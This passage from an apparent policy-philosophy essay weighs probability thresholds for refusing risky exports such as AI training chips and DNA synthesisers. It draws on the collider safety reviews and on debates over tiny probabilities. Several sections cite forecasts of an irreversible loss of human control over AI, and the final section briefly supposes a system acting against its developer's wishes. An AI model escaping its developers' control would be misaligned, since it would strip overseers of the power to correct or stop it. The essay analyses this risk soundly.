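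This weakens the case for the exact formula, but it does not show that a supplier should be less cautious. Many people would rather accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death than a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths, although the second has half the expected toll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* gives this preference as an example of a reasonable attitude that is inconsistent with expected-value arithmetic. Anyone who shares it should want the refusal threshold to fall even faster than the formula implies. The main argument for less caution is that a supplier may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, but this raises its own problems.

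### Uncertain benefits

The million lives saved by the chips are also a forecast. If the chips have only a 10% chance of leading to the medical advances, the expected benefit is 100,000 lives and the threshold falls to 1.25 in 100,000. The formula weights both harm and benefit by their probabilities, so an official who discounts only the harm as speculative is misapplying it.

The benefit can also be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. Counting only the interests of existing people, Bostrom finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Under the formula, if success would do as much good as saving 4 billion lives, the refusal threshold would be 50%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the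 case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom and Kent use similar arithmetic but reach opposite conclusions because Bostrom leaves out future people and counts the much longer lives that existing people might enjoy, while Kent counts future people and mostly leaves out the benefits. For the same chip order, Bostrom's method could give a threshold of 50% and Kent's 1 in 100 billion. Before anyone estimates a probability, they have to decide whose lives count and which benefits to credit to the sale.

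### When refusal adds risk

Refusing a sale can also be dangerous. Suppose a careful developer orders chips, and the supplier thinks the developer's project has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the supplier refuses, there is a 30% chance that a less careful rival will build a similar system, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that nobody will build one. The risk after refusal is 1.5%, so selling adds 0.5 percentage points, which is still forty times the threshold of 1.25 in 10,000. But if the rival's chance of catastrophe were 10%, the risk after refusal would be 3%, and selling to the careful developer would lower the risk by one percentage point.

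The formula can handle this because it uses added risk and not the total. It does require a second estimate, of what happens after a refusal, and that estimate is at least as speculative as the first. A supplier who wants the sale will be tempted to believe in a reckless rival. The supplier should therefore need the same quality of evidence for the rival as for the danger from the buyer. (How to count one supplier's part when several could fill the order is a further problem.)

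*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents an economic model of the race between states. In the model, whether a state should pause depends on the chance of catastrophe and on how far ahead or behind the state is. Above a certain risk, pausing is the state's best response to its rival. The model uses a 15% estimate for the chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely.

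### The case for a fixed threshold

A supplier could accept all of the above in principle and still prefer a rule with one fixed number, for three practical reasons.

A fixed threshold is predictable. If the law requires refusal at 10%, exporters and buyers know what they have to show. Under the formula, a buyer with the same record could pass one year and fail the next because the government changed its mind about the value of an alliance.

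Courts can also more easily review decisions made under a fixed probability limit. Judges can check whether officials estimated the probability and whether the estimate was above the limit. To review a decision made with the formula, they would also have to examine the claimed benefit, which the judges in the F-35 case were very reluctant to do.

A fixed threshold is also harder to manipulate. Suppose a minister wants to approve the chip order although the estimated risk is 1%. The minister can claim that the order will save 100 million lives instead of one million, which raises the threshold from 0.0125% to 1.25% and permits the sale. An opponent can lower the threshold just as easily by counting future generations. Neither claim changes a fixed threshold, so the two sides have to argue about the probability.

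Theoretical work on technology regulation gives this defence some support. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) study a regulator who does not know how a developer learns about a technology or what the developer wants. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by setting a firm limit on quantity and revising it as new information arrives. Without such protection, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they describe how growing but weakly founded optimism may lead developers to go too far, and how a hard limit would stop them. Their limit applies to how much of the technology a developer may build, not to a probability, so the result supports export thresholds only by analogy.

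However, officials can easily get around a fixed threshold by underestimating the probability of harm, as critics accused Canada of doing for Saudi Arabia. No single threshold works for every harm either, as the example of the patrol vehicles and the missiles showed.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by using the formula to write the rule, but not having officials use it to apply the rule. They could set one threshold for isolated killings, a lower one for mass atrocities and a much lower one for civilization-scale harm. Officials would only have to decide which class a harm belongs to and how probable it is. Kent wanted something similar for physics experiments. Society would agree on acceptable bounds in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment would join the debate.

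The numbers would still need to be chosen carefully, because a low monthly limit can allow a high total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at a fixed level, for example 1% a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for 18 months would run a total risk of about 16.5%. Under the formula, even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is acceptable only if it brings a benefit worth 80 million lives.

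### Thresholds for lesser precautions

The most common objection to a falling threshold is that it would forbid almost everything. If the possible harm is 8 billion deaths and a sale is worth one life, the threshold is about 1 in 8 billion, and a determined critic can find some route to disaster that is more probable than that. Kent heard a version of this objection, that strict limits on catastrophic risk would make progress impossible, and answered that safety rules already limit the risk from ordinary dangers such as radioactive waste to one in a million. Kent added that the objectors should first give examples of activities that could not meet a stricter limit. In the collider's case, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the bound on the risk without cancelling the project.

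The objection also assumes that the only choice is between selling and refusing. Refusal is usually the most expensive precaution, so it should have the highest threshold. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, it is worth taking when

added risk > cost of the precaution ÷ (share of the risk removed × severity).

For the million-life chip order, suppose an independent audit of the buyer would cost the equivalent of 1,000 lives in delayed benefits and remove a tenth of the risk. Its threshold is 1,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 1.25 in a million, a hundredth of the refusal threshold. The other figures in this table are also invented, but they show how the duties can build up:

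| Precaution | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Probability at which it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check on the buyer | 10 | 1% | 1.25 in 10 million |
| Independent audit | 1,000 | 10% | 1.25 in a million |
| Delivery in stages | 20,000 | 25% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Refusal | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1.25 in 10,000 |

A supplier who puts the added risk at 1 in 50,000 should therefore investigate the buyer, require an audit and deliver in stages, but need not refuse the sale. If the precautions overlap, each one removes less risk than the table assumes, and the supplier has to recalculate. Export law already works partly this way, since an exporter who suspects that unlisted goods "may be intended" for a missile only has to apply for a licence.

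Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applies the same logic to tsunamis. Suppose that a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Posner argues that sirens, public education and better emergency services would be well worth their cost. For the same risk, moving everyone away from the coast would save more people, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

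A cheap precaution is required at a lower probability of harm than an expensive one only if it reduces the risk enough. If the audit in the example removed less than a thousandth of the risk, its threshold would be higher than the threshold for refusal, and the supplier would have no reason to use it. Parson makes the same criticism of Posner's method, which compares total spending with total loss and leaves out what an extra dollar would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the harm.

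Precautions also affect whether a state should still refuse an export. An audit that removes a tenth of the risk raises the refusal threshold slightly, from 1.25 to about 1.39 in 10,000, because refusal would then prevent only the remaining nine tenths. An audit that removed 99% of the risk would raise the threshold to more than 1 in 100. This is why the Arms Trade Treaty has states consider mitigating measures before they decide whether a risk is overriding.

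Even with separate thresholds, the costs of many precautions can add up. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if each would be worth the cost of preventing on its own. A licensing authority that applied the formula separately to every product and danger could therefore demand too much precaution in total.

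### Irreversibility and the value of delay

Delay is also a precaution, and it can be valuable when the harm is irreversible and the supplier expects to learn more. A supplier who waits can still sell the chips next year, but usually cannot get them back after shipping them.

Suppose the million-life order adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, just below the refusal threshold. Selling now saves a million lives and loses 800,000 on average, for a net gain of 200,000. Waiting a year would save 100,000 fewer lives, but suppose research during that year has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, if it is real, in time to cancel the sale. Waiting then saves 900,000 lives and loses 400,000 on average, for a net gain of 500,000. Delay is therefore better than selling now, even though the risk is too low to require refusal. By the formula for lesser precautions, a delay like this one is worthwhile at any risk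 above 2.5 in 100,000.

If the supplier could switch off the chips in time in nine cases out of ten, selling now would have a net gain of 920,000 lives, compared with 860,000 for waiting, so the supplier should sell now. The case for waiting in this example therefore depends on the harm being hard to reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar result for whole economies. In their model, a new technology may prove disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to abandon it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. This holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk. If a disaster would do great damage, society should often adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth, because its greater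 power would also increase the damage. A short delay also gives up relatively little when the future gains are so large.

The model assumes that time passing without a disaster is evidence of safety. A clean record isn't evidence of safety if the AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a delay has to produce some other kind of evidence.

Gans (2024) challenges a different assumption, that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using it, faster adoption reveals them sooner. This is a good argument for speed when people can still reverse course, but a poor one when the first full-scale failure might kill most of humanity. Even so, a supplier may learn more from a small first delivery than from sending nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider both kinds of learning and recommend a limit on how fast a technology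 can grow, which changes as evidence comes in. An export version of this would deliver chips in stages, with each batch depending on the results of the last.

Delaying development makes later AI models safer only if researchers use the time to find ways of controlling them. Gan distinguishes the danger of running existing models, which continues during a pause, from that of building stronger ones, which a pause only postpones. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models on the original schedule, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under this plan, customers lose about 13% of the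 value of five years of AI services.

Gan's scenario allows a delay of up to twelve months because the closest rival is estimated to need about a year to catch up. If safety research is much less productive than assumed in the scenario, no plan can keep the danger under its limit within that time.

Competing developers may not wait even when waiting would benefit everyone. Uncertainty normally gives a company a reason to postpone an investment it cannot undo, but according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this changes in a race. If a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally, the harm cancels out when each compares going first with going second, so it does not affect when they deploy. A supplier or licensing state that can delay all of them at once does not face this problem.

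## Very small and poorly founded probabilities

Applying a refusal threshold requires an estimate of the added risk. People who doubt that a catastrophe will happen often decline to give an estimate and call the harm speculative. They may mean that its probability is tiny, or that nobody knows the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats the underlying problems, unbounded value and imprecise probabilities, as separate challenges to the standard theory of rational choice.

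A very small probability can be known exactly, such as a lottery ticket's one in 100 million chance of winning. Suppose instead that a new research institute orders a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes custom genetic material. Some biologists put the chance that someone will use it to start a deadly pandemic at one in 50, and others at one in 10 million. An official who dismisses the danger because tiny probabilities don't matter is assuming that the second group is right.

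### Pascal's mugging

The best-known puzzle about tiny probabilities is *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by Bostrom (2009). A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is then 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

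The trick depends on Pascal naming his probability before he hears the size of the offer. Earlier in the dialogue, he avoids a similar trap by giving a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of getting 2,000 times as much. If his probability fell as fast as the promise grew, he would never accept. The mugger avoids this by asking for a single probability that covers every promise, however large.

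A licensing office could face the same problem. Suppose a stranger phones to say that a shipment of steel bolts will end the human race, and the official puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. If the official counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths, and the threshold formula allows the export. If the official also counts 10¹⁷ future people, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths, and the formula forbids it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a similar version of the dialogue, in which the mugger replaces magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future.

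Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that a chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than any modest good you could have for certain, if the outcome is good enough. For harms, the equivalent view is that a supplier should give up any sure benefit to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible enough disaster.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

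The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. The name comes from Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter, according to *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). One of Monton's arguments is that people live only once, and one life is too short for long shots to average out.

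Supporters of a cut-off have never agreed where to put it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some of the proposals. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ.

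The choice of cut-off can determine whether a supplier should refuse an export. The million-life chip order had a refusal threshold of 1.25 in 10,000, just above Buffon's cut-off, so applying his cut-off would not change the decision. When the supplier also counted future generations, the threshold fell to one in 100 billion, a risk that Buffon would ignore but Monton would not.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no cut-off for ignoring small risks can be right. They repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's question of why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk 0.001% larger. A vague cut-off would avoid that question, but it would still have to depend on how many people face the risk. If 10²⁰ people each faced even a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, about 100 million of them would die.

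Their more damaging objection is that a large risk can consist of many small ones. Suppose a ministry ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000. If it grants 1,000 licences that each add an independent risk of one in 100,000, it ignores every one of these risks, although together they come to about 1%. The ministry could apply its cut-off to the total instead, but it would then have to predict every licence it will ever grant. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that regulators cannot make such forecasts, and that a cut-off was attractive mainly because it would save them effort.

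A cut-off is also a bad guide when precaution has no downside. In another of their examples, a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a very small chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. If the committee ignores that chance completely, it has no reason to choose the safer paint.

A cut-off also causes difficulty when every outcome is improbable. Suppose a relief agency will save one of 20,000 villages, chosen at random. Each village's chance of being saved is below Buffon's cut-off, so an official who ignored all such chances would conclude that the agency does no good. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that anyone who wants a cut-off needs a procedure for distinguishing such cases from the mugger's offer, and that the available procedures create new problems.

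Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix in which the decision-maker ranks the outcomes from worst to best and discounts only the extremes at each end, using them to break ties. The relief agency then gets credit for saving a village, and the committee buys the safer paint. But the fix doesn't help the ministry with 1,000 licences, because the ministry still looks at each licence separately.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

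Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, which they call recklessness. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

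Anyone who rejects this conclusion can refuse one of the trades, which means that no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or they can accept that each ticket is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas think both positions are very hard to believe.

The same reasoning applies to harm. A 0.99% chance of killing a million people seems worse than a 1% chance of killing a thousand, and a 0.98% chance of killing a billion seems worse still. The series soon stops if the supplier counts only the 8 billion people now alive, but it can continue for much longer if the supplier also counts future people. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has an upper limit, since a further year of suffering seems to matter no less when there has already been a lot of it.

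Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, mainly because the alternatives look worse. Wilkinson considers our intuitive dislike of it weak evidence because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Rejecting fanaticism can also make distant history relevant to present decisions. Suppose the value of additional good lives levels off as their total number rises. The value of saving a village today then depends on how many good lives there have already been, including those in ancient Egypt, so a licensing official might need information about ancient Egypt to make a decision.

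That would be absurd, but accepting fanaticism also has absurd results. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism would have us spend all our effort on tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be completely certain that such value is impossible.

A licensing official can deal with the telephone call about the bolts without settling this argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. Likewise, the official has no more reason to think that sending the bolts will end the human race than that keeping them will. Barrett doubts that such chances ever cancel out exactly, and with enough lives at stake even the smallest difference would matter. But an official who can't tell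 which choice is riskier has no reason to refuse the licence.

Many of the catastrophes that people seriously discuss are not in this class. According to the *Summary* of a working paper by Petra Kosonen, discounting small probabilities does not justify dismissing the risk of human extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Those claims may still be poorly founded, and the most detailed arguments about how to judge such claims come from particle physics.

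### The safety reviews at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its new collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, and some people feared that it would create a black hole. While trying to reassure them, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned another possibility, which he called "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces most of the later alarm to that remark.

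Wilczek's other possibility was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If the collider made the wrong kind of strangelet, it might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist reviewed the danger for the laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which lists the conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. The lumps would also need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Experts considered each condition unlikely.

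The reviewers also had evidence that did not depend only on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, producing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies comparable to those of an older accelerator. If any had created a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

However, physicists have to make assumptions about how strangelets form and move to derive a limit on the risk from the Moon's survival. If only gold nuclei can make strangelets, and only at rest, the Moon's survival sets no limit. A team of European physicists therefore based their limit on collisions in interstellar space, where a dangerous strangelet would eventually be swept into a star and blow it up. Critics found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but survive long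 enough to destroy the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues replied that anyone can escape every limit by making bad enough assumptions about physics. They also noted that finding a gap in a safety argument does not make the danger any more likely.

Kent criticized what the reviewers had regarded as a small risk, not the theoretical case against strangelets. In the first version of their report, the reviewers used cautious assumptions to derive an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life, and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the reviewers lowered the limit to one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths, withdrew their reassuring comments and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

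The European team put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years, and wrongly concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed in that time.

These figures are only upper limits. But Kent believes the American government relied partly on the first version when it allowed the collider to start. Kent knows of no attempt to renew the authorisation after the reviewers revised that version. Kent calculates that the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations are given no weight.

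The people who judged the risk at Brookhaven had a stake in the experiment. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's European rival. It adds that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reassurance about black holes.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Even an honest analysis can contain a mistake, and Ord and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the risk *if the report's argument is sound*. The full risk is

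(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed).

If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million. The official should therefore put the total risk at about that level, a thousand times the figure in the report.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals examined papers as closely as the leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The European argument about strangelets took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the argument was supposed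 to establish.

Experienced physicists have also been badly wrong when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

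Extremely small probability estimates therefore deserve little trust on their own. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's new collider was below one in 10⁴⁰. The chance that some of the physics behind that number is wrong must be far larger. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* adds that scientists are used to dropping any hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right. That is sensible in everyday research, but even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the error could kill everyone.

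The calculation by Ord and colleagues depends heavily on what the risk would be if the safety argument were flawed, which nobody knows. They partly acknowledge this weakness. If that risk were one in 100 million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be 1.01 in a billion, almost the same as in the original report. The reply from the Brookhaven reviewers therefore has some force. If someone refuted the best argument that pencils are safe, pencils would still be safe. A flaw matters much more when the argument was the only reason to think a plausible danger was unlikely.

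The possibility of error makes less difference to large estimates. Suppose the refusal threshold for the DNA synthesiser is one in 10,000. To approve the sale, the official would have to be at least 99.5% sure that the biologists who estimated one in 50 are wrong, which is much harder than doubting their argument. Even a 0.5% chance that they are right adds one in 10,000 to the total probability.

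Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues in the other direction, that because our evidence is usually too coarse to give a very improbable outcome a definite probability, there is sometimes good reason to treat that probability as zero. This is reasonable for the bolts, because there is no serious evidence of danger. But evidence too coarse to distinguish one in a trillion from zero may also be too coarse to distinguish it from one in a million. If one in a million would matter, the official can't round the probability down to zero just because the evidence is poor.

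### Black holes and the German Constitutional Court

The fear of black holes returned when CERN built the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had generally assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano published a safety analysis that did not depend on any one assumption. Ord and colleagues praise it as a good example of how to reduce the chance that one flaw will ruin a safety case.

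Giddings and Mangano made three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to occur. First, they argued that black holes should evaporate under several different theories. Second, if black holes did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's natural lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

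Ord and colleagues still wanted more work before CERN went ahead. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the risk of catastrophe if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

A German woman living in Switzerland went to court to make Germany, as a member of CERN, act against the collider experiments, arguing that the state's duty to protect life required it. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint. The judges held that she had not coherently explained how the collider would destroy the Earth. They said that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that someone who doubts an established theory has to address the evidence for it. They added that the size of the feared harm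 did not remove the need for such an explanation.

In the Kalkar case, the same court had held that even a remote probability of a serious accident obliged the legislature to act. The two decisions are compatible. Everyone knew how a reactor could release radiation, so the argument in Kalkar was about how likely a release was. In the CERN case, the judges wanted an explanation of how a disaster could happen before they would consider its probability.

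The requirement prevents people from blocking research merely by imagining a large enough disaster. But it also requires a private citizen to out-argue the world's particle physicists, and it would not have caught the error that Tegmark and Bostrom found and the specialists had missed. A court may have to accept these drawbacks, because it can only decide between the arguments in front of it. A licensing authority has less excuse for waiting until an outsider describes a route to disaster, because it can commission its own experts to look for one.

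### Two versions of the precautionary principle

Many treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, summarises it as the idea that if an activity can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, governments should act to prevent that catastrophe even if science has not fully established the cause and effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that, without further limits, the principle forbids everything. Selling the DNA synthesiser might lead to a pandemic, but refusing to sell it might too, if the institute would have used it to develop a vaccine.

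The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by restricting the principle to cases that meet four conditions. In those cases, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner takes three of the conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds the condition that the feared outcomes are realistic.

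The synthesiser meets the first condition, because the biologists' estimates differ by a factor of 200,000. Whether it meets the second depends on the institute's intended use. The supplier gives up little by refusing if the synthesiser would speed up research into a new perfume, but a great deal if it could save thousands of lives, in which case Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

Sunstein's own proposal, the anti-catastrophe principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), covers more cases. It also concerns catastrophes to which officials cannot assign reliable probabilities, but lets them take precautions even when they value what they are giving up, as long as the loss is not extreme. They should prefer the cheapest precautions that work, and check that the precautions do not carry catastrophic risks of their own. Sunstein's principle might support requiring the synthesiser to screen every order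 for dangerous sequences, even if the institute's work was too valuable to justify refusal.

Sunstein's last requirement leads to an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Manson argues that if a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify action, we can always imagine an equally speculative catastrophe that the action might cause. A treaty to limit greenhouse gases might bring on an economic depression, which might lead to political instability and then nuclear war. The principle would then require governments both to adopt the treaty and to reject it.

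This is close to the argument about the pencil. Imagined disasters on opposite sides cancel out when there is no more reason to believe in one than in the other. Gardiner and Sunstein can therefore answer Manson only if officials can tell a realistic danger from an imaginary one, and Gardiner's condition alone does not give them a way to do so.

### What makes a mechanism credible

The least demanding test is that someone can describe the steps from the sale to the catastrophe. The claim from the stranger who telephoned about the bolts fails this test. But Manson's route from a climate treaty to nuclear war passes, so almost any story an inventive person can put together would pass too.

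A stricter test, close to that of the German court, is whether the known objections to the account can be answered. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The fear had a clear mechanism, a chain reaction between nitrogen nuclei. According to Kent, their calculations gave convincing reasons to think that the reaction could not sustain itself. The physicists were right to investigate, and afterwards the mechanism was no longer credible, although the report by Konopinski and colleagues still recommended further work.

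One can also reasonably ask whether any part of the mechanism has been observed. Nobody has detected a strangelet, so every step of the strangelet scenario was hypothetical. By contrast, several parts of the danger from the DNA synthesiser have been observed. Researchers have built live viruses from synthetic DNA, governments have run biological weapons programmes, and natural pandemics have killed millions. Only the combination of these into an engineered pandemic remains speculative. A danger of this kind usually also produces smaller accidents, such as laboratory infections, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against the frequency of such lesser disasters.

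Finally, the mechanism has to make the harm more likely with the sale than without it. Depressions can contribute to wars, as Manson's story requires, but so can droughts and floods, which a climate treaty is meant to prevent. Unless someone can show which effect is larger, the story gives no reason to reject the treaty.

These tests can support different decisions. A supplier who has only a description of the steps may still have reason to spend a week investigating, because a minor precaution is worth taking at a much lower probability of harm than a refusal is. It seems right to refuse a sale only if the account has survived informed criticism, some of its steps have independent support, and the sale would make the harm more likely. The synthesiser would qualify for further consideration, while strangelets would justify a careful review but probably not a ban.

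The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed a related rule that ignores risks if they are sufficiently *abnormal*, instead of sufficiently improbable. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. Human extinction caused by a shipment of bolts would need one, but a particular lottery ticket winning would not, even though it is very unlikely. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, reject Smith's theory because it still relies on a threshold below which people may ignore a risk. This criticism applies less to a mechanism test if the test only decides which harms to estimate. An official can reopen the question whenever someone finds a new way for an export to cause disaster, and should then add up the small risks that share a credible mechanism.

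Passing the test does not establish the probability of harm. The biologists may agree on every step from the synthesiser to a pandemic and still disagree about how often anyone would try it. Failing the test does not prove that a product is safe, either. Before Castle Bravo, nobody had thought of the reaction that more than doubled the explosion, so nobody could have described it. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests setting up a separate team whose only task is to find flaws in the case for safety, and Ord and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of criticism between two such teams. A supplier could pay for this before first selling any product whose failure might be irreversible.

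## Accidents, replaceable suppliers and shares of a large risk

An official who has found a credible route from a sale to a catastrophe must still decide which event to estimate. The arms tests concern a violation by an identifiable user, such as the riot police who might turn the border guard's vehicles on a crowd. A training run could end in catastrophe without such a violation. The developer might release a system with an unnoticed fault. A criminal group might steal the finished system and use it to design a pathogen. Or the system might act against its developer's wishes, and the developer might be unable to stop it. An official who estimated only the chance that the buyer would commit a crime could get an answer close to zero and approve a very dangerous project.

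### Whether "commit or facilitate" covers an accident

Casey-Maslen and colleagues read "facilitate" broadly in the Arms Trade Treaty's clause on serious violations. On their reading, weapons count if soldiers could use them to round up people whom others later execute by different means. They also rely on the International Law Commission's rules on states that help other states break the law. Under those rules, the help must contribute significantly to the unlawful act but need not be essential to it. It can count even if it added very little to the victims' injuries.

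That is probably wide enough to cover theft. If a terrorist group stole an AI system and used it in an attack, the chips used to train the system would have facilitated the attack, though two or three steps removed. Article 7 doesn't mention diversion, which is the loss of goods to someone unauthorised, but Casey-Maslen and colleagues think an official must consider it anyway. The official would then be judging how well the buyer guards its systems more than what it intends.

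Accidents are harder to fit under these tests, mainly because a violation requires someone who was bound by a rule and broke it. Intent is less of an obstacle. According to the commentary, a state can normally be responsible for a violation it did not intend. If an army's AI system shelled a town because of a programming error, that could be a serious violation. But the law of armed conflict does not govern a private laboratory in peacetime, and human rights law mainly binds governments. A lawyer might argue that the developer's government violated human rights by failing to regulate the laboratory, but the chips did not facilitate that failure. If the makers lose control of the system, the case is weaker still, because no treaty binds a computer program.

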